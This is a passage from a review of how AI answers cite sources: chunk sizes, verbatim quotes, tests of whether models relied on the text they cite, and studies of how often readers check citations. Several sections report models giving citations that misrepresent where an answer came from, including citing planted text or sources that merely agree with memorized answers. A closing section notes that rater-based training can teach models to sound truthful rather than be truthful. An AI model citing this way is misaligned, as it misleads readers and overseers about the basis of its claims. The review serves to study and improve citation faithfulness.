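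Another test in the paper avoids that problem. The researchers chose the best k for each dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half, without sorting by volume. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. However, this test no longer holds the amount of text constant, and it still measures precision by the chunk.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports p = 0.00003 for all 16 peaks falling at settings coarser than the finest, which assumes that the finest setting had an even chance of being best each time. But each comparison had three or four settings, so a coarser one would be best most of the time even if chunk size made no difference. On that basis, and treating the 16 comparisons as independent, the chance of all 16 peaks falling at coarser settings is about 0.6%, which is still small but about 200 times the reported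 figure.

To check the automatic judge, the researchers scored 200 statements themselves without knowing the model, dataset or chunk size. Their F1 scores matched the judge's exactly in 81.0% of cases, with little difference between fine, intermediate and coarse chunks (82.9%, 79.7% and 80.3%). So the judge doesn't seem biased toward one size. But they also marked whole chunks as relevant or irrelevant, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show whether counting chunks is fair.

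*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an older study with a different scoring rule, found a similar pattern when models summarised Chinese web pages. Cutting the maximum passage length from 512 to 256 lowered citation F1 from 58.2 to 51.3 for ChatGPT, and from about 52 to 43 for two smaller models trained on the task. The share of ChatGPT's sentences with support somewhere in the input fell only from 88.9% to 86.5%, so the shorter passages mostly hurt its citing rather than its writing. However, shorter passages make this test harder, because the model has more of them to find.

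The case for having each label cover somewhat more than a sentence seems fairly good, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and a 79% gain in F1 does not mean the evidence is 79% better.

### Quotes that stop too early

Quotes have no fixed units, and none of this work tested them. A model quoting the history page could copy all three sentences about the bridge, or join the first and third with an ellipsis. The counting problem also disappears, because a long quote is still one citation. Models may still choose their quotes poorly.

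In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the user highlights a fact in an answer and gets back the source words that support it. A model first rewrites the fact so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". The model then copies the supporting words, and software finds them in the source.

The researchers checked only 20 examples by hand for each method and task. In summaries, the complete documents supported 91.5% of the facts, but the copied words supported only 39.0%. In question answering, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. The quotes often left out the document's broader subject. In one case, the copied words covered several issues in a judge's confirmation hearings but didn't mention that the hearings were for the Supreme Court.

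An automatic measure on a larger sample isolates the effect of missing names. In summaries, the copied words supported 62.5% of the facts as first worded, but 49.7% once names replaced the pronouns in those facts. In question answering, the two figures were nearly the same (65.1% and 65.4%), so missing names can't fully explain weak quotes.

Letting a model choose where a quote starts and ends therefore doesn't solve the bridge problem. A model that has just written about the Tarn Street bridge can interpret "it" without the first sentence, which names the bridge, so it may leave that sentence out of the quote. A paragraph label includes the name either way.

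Developers can ask the model to include the context. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) includes a prompt that tells GPT-5.1 to extract evidence word for word, typically one sentence at a time but more where that preserves essential context. The instruction is sensible, but models won't necessarily follow it.

### Highlighting a sentence inside its paragraph

One argument for fine labels is that they give the reader less to read. Hirsch and colleagues used human annotations of news summaries to calculate how much source text is cited for each fact. The average is 128 characters if the citation contains only the relevant words, 279 if it contains the full sentences, and 4,680 if it contains the full documents. Quoting whole sentences therefore adds about 150 characters, or about two lines, while citing whole documents adds thousands.

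Very short citations can also take work to check. When Wang and colleagues scored their 200 statements, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the chunks were only one or two sentences long. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. This is their impression, as they did not time themselves.

A design could cite a paragraph and highlight a sentence or phrase within it. *Attribute First, then Generate* comes closest to testing this, with a method that highlights short spans inside the documents. Judges found that the highlighted words alone fully supported 79.9% of sentences in summaries, compared with 89.3% for numbers that stood for whole documents. In question answering, the highlights did better, at 94.4% against 87.6%. Checking the highlights took roughly half as long as checking whole documents.

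Of 109 sentences that the judges marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the highlight or the one next to it. Readers can quickly find those details when they see the highlight in its paragraph, but not when they see only the extracted words.

To highlight a passage, software must find its words on the page, which is difficult in PDFs because line breaks, superscripts and reference markers interrupt the text. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Preserving Alignment for Robust Evidence Localization in Scientific PDFs*, tried to locate quotes from 1,020 chemistry papers. Plain text search found 43.6% of the quotes. Matching against a cleaned-up copy of the text and mapping each match back to the original characters found 92.6%.

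Highlights may also discourage people from reading the rest. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to maths and reading questions were correct, some with the key facts highlighted and some without. They were about a quarter faster with highlights but recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without. Results varied widely between participants, and the highlights were in the question and the model's reasoning, not in a cited paragraph, so it is unclear how far this applies to citations.

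## Whether the model relied on the source it cites

When the resident asks about the Tarn Street bridge, a model may take the date from its training text and add [2] only because passage 2 gives the same date. The citation is valid and passage 2 supports the claim, but the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Another model, with no information about the bridge from training, could produce the same line by taking the date from passage 2.

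A model relies on a source if the source's text influenced what it wrote. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the input, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from prior knowledge and then cites a source that agrees. In their example, a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says the same. Since the model already knew this, the citation is very weak evidence that the answer came from the page.

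A model can also rely on a source that doesn't support its claim. If it misreads passage 2 and writes "November 2021 [2]", the passage still led to the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. A search for support would find nothing for "November", but a search for the cause should lead to passage 2, where a person could spot the misreading.

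### When support is enough

A resident who opens and reads passage 2 only needs it to support the answer. The passage gives the date, so how the model arrived at that date doesn't matter to the resident.

Whether the model relied on the passage matters more to a reader who won't read it and takes the citation as a sign that the answer came from the council. Wallat and colleagues worry mainly about such readers, particularly in law and medicine, where the documents are hard to check.

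Whether the model relied on its sources also matters to anyone who judges a system by a sample of its answers. A model that ignores its sources will look reliable as long as they agree with what it learned in training. It will start to fail when the sources contain something newer than its training text, and this failure can't be predicted from the sample.

Reliance can also affect which evidence the reader sees. If a fourth passage said that cars returned in November, a model that had already settled on October could cite [2] and leave out [4]. The citation would fully support the claim, but the resident wouldn't learn that the sources give different months.

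A model may have relied on a source even if it adds the citation after the claim (a post-hoc citation). GopherCite wrote its quote after its claim, but the source was already in the input and may have shaped the claim. Reliance is impossible only if the model never saw the source, as in the ALCE baseline that answered from memory and had passages attached later. Wallat and colleagues consider any citation added by a separate later step unfaithful by design. That seems slightly too strong when the model has read the documents, since the later step may happen to pick the one the model used, though nothing in the procedure makes this likely.

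### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding irrelevant text to the input. They reasoned that if the answer stays the same, its citations should too. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They asked it 1,444 real user questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, with passages from Wikipedia.

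1. The model answers from five passages and attaches citations to short pieces of its answer, typically about four tokens long.
2. The researchers append one of those pieces to a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its input.
4. If the same words reappear in the answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for them.

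In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text as well as documents 1 and 2.

| Altered document | Tests | Same words reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
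|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant in the model's own judgement, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This figure is the highest of three rates, excludes the tests in which the wording changed, and applies to documents that the researchers had altered, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

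The test also shows more about how the model chooses citations than about where its answers come from. Command-R+ may have taken the actor's name from documents 1 and 2 and then cited every document that contained it. In that case, the citations to documents 1 and 2 are faithful and only the Nixon citation is wrong.

Some altered documents might also have been real evidence, especially those already on the right subject. To check, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. The model reproduced the original words in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had the documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents were probably insufficient, but this is a weak check because the model usually failed to reproduce the words even from the documents it had cited.

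Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found lower rates. When they planted four words in a passage the model had not cited, the model switched its citation to that passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set of web texts. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

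One likely reason for the lower rates is that Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the real source. Command-R+ cited about three documents per statement and could add another. The models, prompts and planted words also differed.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they planted nothing. It mattered most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages after planting, but it had cited all of them before planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages it already cited. When they counted only citations on the sentence in question, the rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to particular statements, so counting citations anywhere in the answer doesn't explain their 55%.

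Khan and Bhuyan concede that the results can be interpreted another way. The planted words are in the altered passage, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages, so citing that passage could be a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt. They didn't check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None did detectably better than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web texts. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points. The rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. However, the agents were given fixed passages and could not search as they had in training.

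### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal causes of a citation in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

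Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the word is the same in both runs. Whether the model cited the document apparently depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The activations at the answer word mattered less than the researchers would have expected if the citation depended on how the model had found its answer. The researchers suggest that answering and citing may run in parallel.

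The evidence for that suggestion is thin because the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer. Most of the work also used a single document, so it concerns whether the model cites at all rather than which of several sources it cites.

### Taking the cited text away

Context ablation is a more direct test of reliance. It removes text from the input and measures how likely the model still is to write the same statement. Let C be all the supplied text, E the cited part and r the statement. The model has already written r, so software only has to compute its probability with three different inputs:

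1. With all of C in the input, how likely is r?
2. With E removed, does r become less likely? If so, the model needed the cited text.
3. With only E left, does r stay likely? If so, the cited text was enough for the model.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn these comparisons into two scores:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

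When they add the two, log p(r | C) cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Here are some invented probabilities for the claim that cars returned in October 2021, with natural logarithms:

| Case | All text | Without E | Only E | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model read the date, cites [2] | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Model knew the date, cites [2] | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
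| Model read the date, cites [3] | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −2.30 | −2.35 |

The first two answers look identical to the resident, but their necessity scores are very different. Their sufficiency scores barely differ, because a model that has memorized the date will give it with almost any input. Sufficiency does show that the third citation is faulty, since the cost of the repairs doesn't indicate the date.

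A low necessity score doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. If a fourth passage also contained the date October 2021, removing passage 2 would leave the date in the input, and the probability would barely fall even if the model had relied on passage 2.

ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, partly solves this by removing many random combinations of sentences. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the log-odds of the statement from the sentences that remain:

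log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d

Each v is 1 if that sentence is still in the input and 0 if not, and its weight w is the sentence's score. If two sentences both contain the date, both can get credit because some combinations remove both. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the number of trials low. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 combinations were enough for a source of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 trials.

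If the model answered from memory, all the weights should be close to zero, and ContextCite should not attribute the statement to any source. Someone still has to choose a cut-off, because a passage can slightly raise the probability of a statement the model could have made from memory. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by at least a factor of two. By that standard, the model that could give the bridge's date from memory did not use passage 2.

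### Choosing citations by their effect

Chuang and colleagues used their reward to improve LongCite-8B, the model that cites numbered sentences in long documents. After each statement, the model proposed ten citations, and software kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions and no human labels. They scored the results on LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges support:

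| Method | Citation F1 | Average tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, run again | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Training on the better citations | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 100.8 |

The "best of ten" method changes only the citations, not the statements, so the gain in F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 can't come from the model using its sources better. F1 also doesn't measure reliance on a source. The result does show that text that makes the model more likely to write a statement also tends to support that statement, so ablation is a useful way to find good citations without a human judge.

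The reward can be only slightly higher for a good citation than for a bad one. For one sentence in a summary of a government report, the correct citation was sentences 302, 303 and 306, which scored 0.578. The model's original citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305, but still scored 0.547.

Part of the improvement comes from citing more text. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, choosing the best of ten raised F1 from 64.1 to 68.8. With a tighter length limit that kept citations about as short as the originals, F1 rose to 66.4, about half the gain.

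The preferred citations in training were slightly longer than the rejected originals, so the model could learn to cite more instead of citing better. Chuang and colleagues countered this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. F1 on HotpotQA was 64.1 before this training, 71.5 after training with length balancing, and 60.5 after training without it. Without balancing, the average citation also grew to 153 tokens.

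The comparison with ContextCite is not quite fair, because SelfCite started from a model that had already learned to cite from the LongCite examples, whereas ContextCite was applied to a standard Llama 3.1 8B. When Chuang and colleagues started from the standard model and first trained it to cite on ContextCite's output, their full method reached 71.5, only 2.6 points above ContextCite with 256 ablations. ContextCite is also designed to find whatever caused a statement, so it loses marks for support when it correctly identifies a passage that the model misread.

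Ablation did much better than asking the same standard model to write its own citations, which scored 19.7. A small model may cite its sources poorly even when its probabilities contain useful information about them, though trouble with the citation format could also explain part of the low score.

### Does quoting first make the model use the text?

Ablation works the same way for numbers and quotes, because software can find and remove the cited text in either case. A verbatim quote shows that the model located the words, but not that it relied on them. A model that could give the bridge's date without the source could copy the sentence about cars as easily as it could write [2].

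The order of claim and evidence is a more plausible influence. When the quote comes first, the probability of the response becomes:

P(quote | question, documents) × P(claim | quote, question, documents)

The quote can affect the claim only if the quote comes first. Even then it might not, because a model that has memorized the date October 2021 may choose a quote that agrees with it. Source numbers can also come before the claim, as they do in CAGE.

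Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, built a system called ReClaim that alternates between quotes and claims, always writing the quote first. These are some of their results on ASQA with small Llama models. Support is the share of claims that the evidence establishes, and the last column is the share of expected short answers that the response contains:

| Method | What the model sees when it writes a claim | Support | Answers found |
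|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, numbered citations | All passages | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| Prompted, quote first | All passages | 77.7 | 50.7 |
| Trained, quote first | All passages | 68.2 | 53.3 |
| Two trained models, quote first | Only the quotes and earlier claims | 92.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained for quotes only, claim summarises the quote | Only the latest quote | 94.5 | 33.0 |

The first two rows seem to favour quoting first, but they compare numbers for whole passages with copied sentences, so the order was not the only difference. ChatGPT showed no such benefit on the same questions, scoring 74.5 with numbers and 72.5 with quotes first. Only about three quarters of the prompted quotes matched the source. The support score compared each claim with the quote as the model had written it, so an invented quote could count as good evidence.

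The larger difference is between the third and fourth rows. Both methods write the quote first and force it to match the source, but support rises from 68.2 to 92.1 when a separate model writes the claims without seeing the passages. Xia and colleagues conclude that the single trained model had not learned to base its claims only on the preceding quote. The separate training may account for some of the gain, but the last row also suggests that hiding the passages matters, because the model that wrote the claims there had no special training.

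Hiding the passages comes closer to guaranteeing that the model relies on what it cites than changing the order does. A model that sees only the quotes can't take a fact from elsewhere in the documents, although it can still add one from memory. A possible drawback is that the short summaries in the last row contained far fewer of the expected answers.

*Attribute First, then Generate* also selects the evidence before writing, but the writing model still sees the text around the selected words. The model probably picked up details from that text that were missing from the selected words, so selecting the evidence first did not confine it to that evidence.

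*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* compares FullCite, which writes the claim before the evidence, with ReClaim, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. ReClaim scored higher than FullCite's constrained version at finding the annotated snippets on all three datasets with Qwen3-8B, but on only one with Gemma 3 12B. The paper describes ReClaim as writing the claim first, whereas ReClaim's own paper puts the evidence first, so it is unclear which order the researchers ran. The methods also differ in training and in whether they must name a document.

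In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compare citing during writing with adding or checking citations after a draft. They report a trade-off between how much of the answer has citations and how often those citations are correct, and find that retrieval affects quality most in both cases. They do not compare putting the quote before the claim with putting it after, within a single response.

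None of these experiments settles whether quoting first makes a model rely on its source. To test this, researchers could give one model the same questions and passages, varying whether it writes the evidence before or after each claim and whether it uses numbers or quotes. They would then change a fact in the source, such as moving the cars' return from October to November, and count how often the claim changed with it.

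## What readers can check, and what they do check

A reader can open a cited passage and compare it with the answer, but can't see whether the model relied on that passage. The work this comparison takes depends on how much of the evidence the citation shows. Most people who read AI answers don't make the comparison, so what they see without opening the passage also matters.

### The steps of a check

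To check a claim, a reader has to find the cited text, read it and judge whether it establishes the claim. The reader also has to judge whether the source is reliable and whether the surrounding text changes what the cited words mean. The formats leave different parts of this work to the reader:

| Step | Bare number | Number with lookup | Verbatim quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the text | Reader opens the source and searches it | Software shows the passage, and the reader finds the relevant part | The text is next to the claim |
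| Make sure the words are real | Reader sees them in the source | Software copied them | Reader or software compares them with the source |
| Read | As much as the search requires | The passage | Usually a sentence |
| Judge support | Reader | Reader | Reader |
| Judge the context | Reader has the whole source open | Reader sees as much as the passage includes | Reader has to open the source |
| Judge reliability | Reader | Reader | Reader |

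With any citation format, readers still have to judge for themselves whether the source supports the claim. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM link statements in an answer to the user's documents but don't show which statements most need checking. A quote doesn't show how reliable its source is, either. "Cars returned in October" looks the same whether it comes from the council or from an anonymous comment.

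Even peer reviewers, whose job includes checking citations, find it difficult. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 reviewers, of whom 178 named lack of time as a difficulty, 96 named mental effort, and 75 said they couldn't tell why an author had chosen a particular citation. A quote would often make the reason clear, because it shows which words the author had in mind.

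### The case for a short quote

*Verifiable by Construction* argues for quotes in medicine because clinicians may not have time to compare an answer with its sources. If the evidence is next to the claim, they should be able to judge the claim faster and more precisely.

Suppose an answer says that the Tarn Street repairs cost £3.15 million and cites a forty-page council report by number. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading the report would take more than an hour. Searching it for "3.15" would take seconds, but a resident who finds the figure there may stop looking. If the answer instead quotes "The council had set aside £3.15 million for the repairs", the resident reads ten words and sees that the figure is the budget, not the cost.

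A citation number can work nearly as well as a quote if software looks up the passage and displays it. The resident can read a 100-word passage in about 25 seconds. Most of the time saved comes from showing a short piece of text, whether the model copied it or software fetched it.

### What a short quote can hide

Now suppose that a haulier asks whether a ten-tonne lorry can cross the bridge, and the council's page reads:

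> The Tarn Street bridge is open to all vehicles again. The new deck passed its load test in October. Until work on the parapets ends, lorries over 7.5 tonnes must use the Mill Lane crossing.

The model answers yes and quotes the first sentence. The quote is exact, the source is reliable, and the words seem to establish the claim. But the restriction two sentences later reverses the answer, and the quote gives the haulier no reason to read on. A number for the first sentence alone would hide the restriction too, so the danger comes from the short extract rather than from quoting itself. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) similarly warns that even a correctly cited passage can mislead a reader who doesn't know its context.

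*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives real examples of quotes taken out of context. One answer about lithium batteries quoted a sentence on how to isolate lithium metal, followed by "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the Wikipedia article, "these uses" are industrial ones such as glass, grease and batteries, but in the answer the phrase seems to refer to isolating the metal. Another answer, about the right to property in India, quoted a statement that appeared on the source page only as part of an exam question asking students whether it was correct.

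In a sample of 1,383 citations from quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found just three that supported nothing in their sentence, all because the quote was taken out of context. But the people who judged the citations saw only about 1,000 characters of each source, so they could have missed a qualification elsewhere in the source.

### How long a check takes

The same study timed 31 paid annotators as they judged whether the cited sources supported everything in a sentence. GPT-4 first answered questions almost entirely in quotes, which averaged 14.5 words. It then rewrote each answer as a paraphrase, as a shorter version that could drop and combine facts, and as a version with added information. The researchers compared these with answers from Google's Gemini and with answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory, to which Google's software later added citations. The 480 questions included ordinary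 web searches, medical questions and requests to explain something to a child.

Paraphrasing a quoted answer raised the checking time per sentence by more than 40%. Sentences written from memory took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones, perhaps partly because they averaged 3.1 citations each instead of 1.2. Checking time also rose among fully supported sentences, so unsupported claims can't explain the whole difference.

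| Form of answer | Sentences without full support | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly quotes | 134 of 1,381 (10%) | 57 |
| Paraphrase | 145 of 1,288 (11%) | 60 |
| Shorter rewrite | 115 of 776 (15%) | 33 |
| Rewrite with added information | 216 of 907 (24%) | 38 |
| From memory, citations attached later | 520 of 920 (57%) | 34 |
| Gemini | 1,157 of 1,391 (83%) | 48 |

In the quoted answers, about two thirds of these failures were sentences with no citation, which a reader can spot immediately. In the paraphrases and shorter rewrites, most were sentences that the sources only partly supported, and a reader has to read the sources to notice that.

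The annotators found quoted answers less useful than the rewrites. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer described both films and both directors in four quotes but didn't include the answer, which was no. The shorter rewrite did. Quoted answers also tended to be too long, or too difficult for a child. Their length doesn't seem to have cancelled out the time saved in checking. When the researchers timed whole answers, the results were noisier, but the shorter rewrites took about as long to check as the quoted answers, or longer.

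All the answers in the experiment had numbered citations, and the annotators always saw the sources beside the answer with the cited words highlighted. Only the wording of the answer varied, so the experiment did not compare citing by number with citing by quote. The instructions also told the annotators to trust that every quotation was word for word, so they did not have to check the wording against the source, as readers of freely copied quotes must unless software has done it.

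### How often people look

Those annotators were paid to check every sentence. Four studies give some idea of how often other people look at a citation.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate its answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

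| Readers | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 900 US adults using Google | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits to pages with an overview |
| 197 chatbot users who saw citations | Hovering over a number, which showed a web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| 12 students judging accuracy | Hovering over a reference, or clicking it | At most about 22% and 12%, both in ChatGPT |
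| 308 people answering questions with Theta | Clicking one of three links under the answer | 25.8% of answers with links |

These rates measure different actions, so they are only roughly comparable. The lowest comes from people using Google for their own purposes, and many of their searches may not have needed checking. It may also be slightly too low, because the researchers collected the search pages in April, after the searches, and counted at most three sources per overview. The people who used Theta had much more reason to check, since the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong. The click rate was 63.8% in a related study, in which participants thought aloud while a researcher observed them.

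The averages also don't show how widely people differed. Of the 308 people who used Theta, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked one every time they had the chance.

Readers think some sentences need a citation more than others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one should have a citation. People chose medical sentences over those in every other category more often than not, and over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time. The study measured which citations people say they want, but didn't test whether they check them.

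Readers look at previews of sources much more often than they open the sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay with help from a chatbot. Each source had a card with its title, website and a snippet of text. When the cards were in a column beside the answer, participants hovered over them 33 times on average but opened a source only 2.6 times. The task probably inflated these numbers, because every essay had to cite at least four sources.

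A convenient preview may also discourage people from opening the source. When the card popped up beside the citation, participants opened 1.2 sources on average and read them for 23 seconds in total. When they had to press a button to see the cards, they opened 4.5 and read for 69 seconds. This habit would be harmful if a card showed the haulier only the first sentence about the bridge. The researchers scored the essays for critical thinking and did not count factual errors, so it is unclear whether the habit did any harm here.

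### Trust without looking

Ding and colleagues tested how bare citation numbers affect trust. Participants rated their trust, from 1 to 10, in answers with no citation, with [1], or with [1,2,3,4,5]. The numbers led some participants to relevant web pages and others to pages that belonged to other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

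Participants who saw only "[1]" could not tell whether the citation was random. The lower ratings for random citations therefore probably came from people who hovered over at least one number, unless the groups differed by chance.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had looked at. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when participants had looked, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Looking may have removed the extra trust, but people may also have looked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the pattern. Participants who looked saw only a web address, from which they could spot an irrelevant source but couldn't tell whether a relevant one supported the claim.

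Trusting a model less doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the claims in an AI answer about research papers beside the evidence for them. When using the interface, participants reported significantly less trust in the model, but their reliance on its output did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that learning a new interface under time pressure left participants little energy for editing.

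### Errors caught

The experiment with Theta measured what matters most for safety, which is whether people reject a wrong answer. This is how often participants ended up with the right answer:

| What Theta showed | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

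Links helped people reject wrong answers, but more than two thirds still accepted them. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit.

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of that gap. More worrying, most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The links led to whole web pages, so participants had to find the evidence themselves. Quotes might have helped, but the experiment didn't include any.

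The same data show why trust is a poor measure of whether readers check sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Links also made participants right more often in this condition, but most were still wrong.

A system can prompt people to open a source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a pilot with six people, who opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. Participants who opened the source accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. These figures need caution even for a pilot, because combined with the paper's overall acceptance rates, they imply that participants who did not open the source accepted about 62% of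 answers with a matching source and 99% of those with an unrelated one, though they couldn't have known which sources matched.

The best evidence for extracts comes from a small study in *Attribution Gradients*. Its interface splits a cited sentence into separate claims and shows extracts from the sources that support or contradict each one. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, spent ten minutes examining one claim with this interface and ten minutes on another with a tool that answers questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool went with each rewrite gave an average score of 4.00 for the new interface and 2.87 for the other. The rewrites were also more faithful to the evidence (4.00 against 2.87).

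Showing contradicting excerpts is a sensible response to the lorry problem, since a search for text that contradicts "a ten-tonne lorry can cross" should find the restriction. But while all fifteen participants viewed supporting excerpts, only seven chose to view contradicting ones. The interface also differed from the other tool in many ways, so the study can't show how much the excerpts contributed.

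### What remains untested with readers

None of these studies gave some readers a number and others a verbatim quote for the same claims, then counted the errors each group caught. Ding and colleagues compared numbered citations with no citations, He and Liu gave all their readers snippets, and the annotators who checked quoted answers always had the source open beside them.

The results suggest that most readers will see only the evidence that appears without a click. That is a good reason to display the supporting words by default, as a quote or through lookup. It is much less clear whether readers would then catch more errors. A quote points to evidence, as Theta's links did, but it also makes an answer look better justified, as Theta's explanations did. The links and explanations had opposite effects on people who received a wrong answer. In *HoT*, highlighting the key facts made students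 faster but worse at spotting wrong answers. Quotes could have the same effect, particularly when a quote is exact but its source contradicts it two sentences later.

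## Evidence in training and in human oversight

When a paid rater accepts a wrong answer during training, the model learns to write more answers like it, whereas a reader's mistake may harm only that reader. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, so the model improves through trial and scoring instead of copying examples.

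Suppose a rater has to choose between "Cars could use the Tarn Street bridge again from October 2021" and "The Tarn Street bridge reopened to all traffic on 14 June 2021, following a final safety inspection". The second answer is wrong, but the exact date and the mention of an inspection make it sound better informed. A rater with no sources may well prefer it, and training will then reward invented detail. More generally, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

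### How GopherCite learned from raters

Menick and colleagues built GopherCite partly so that raters could judge an answer without researching it. A rater saw a question and two answers, each split into a claim and a quote, and marked whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation, and supported if its quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any extra information or knew it was false. They then chose the better answer or declared a tie.

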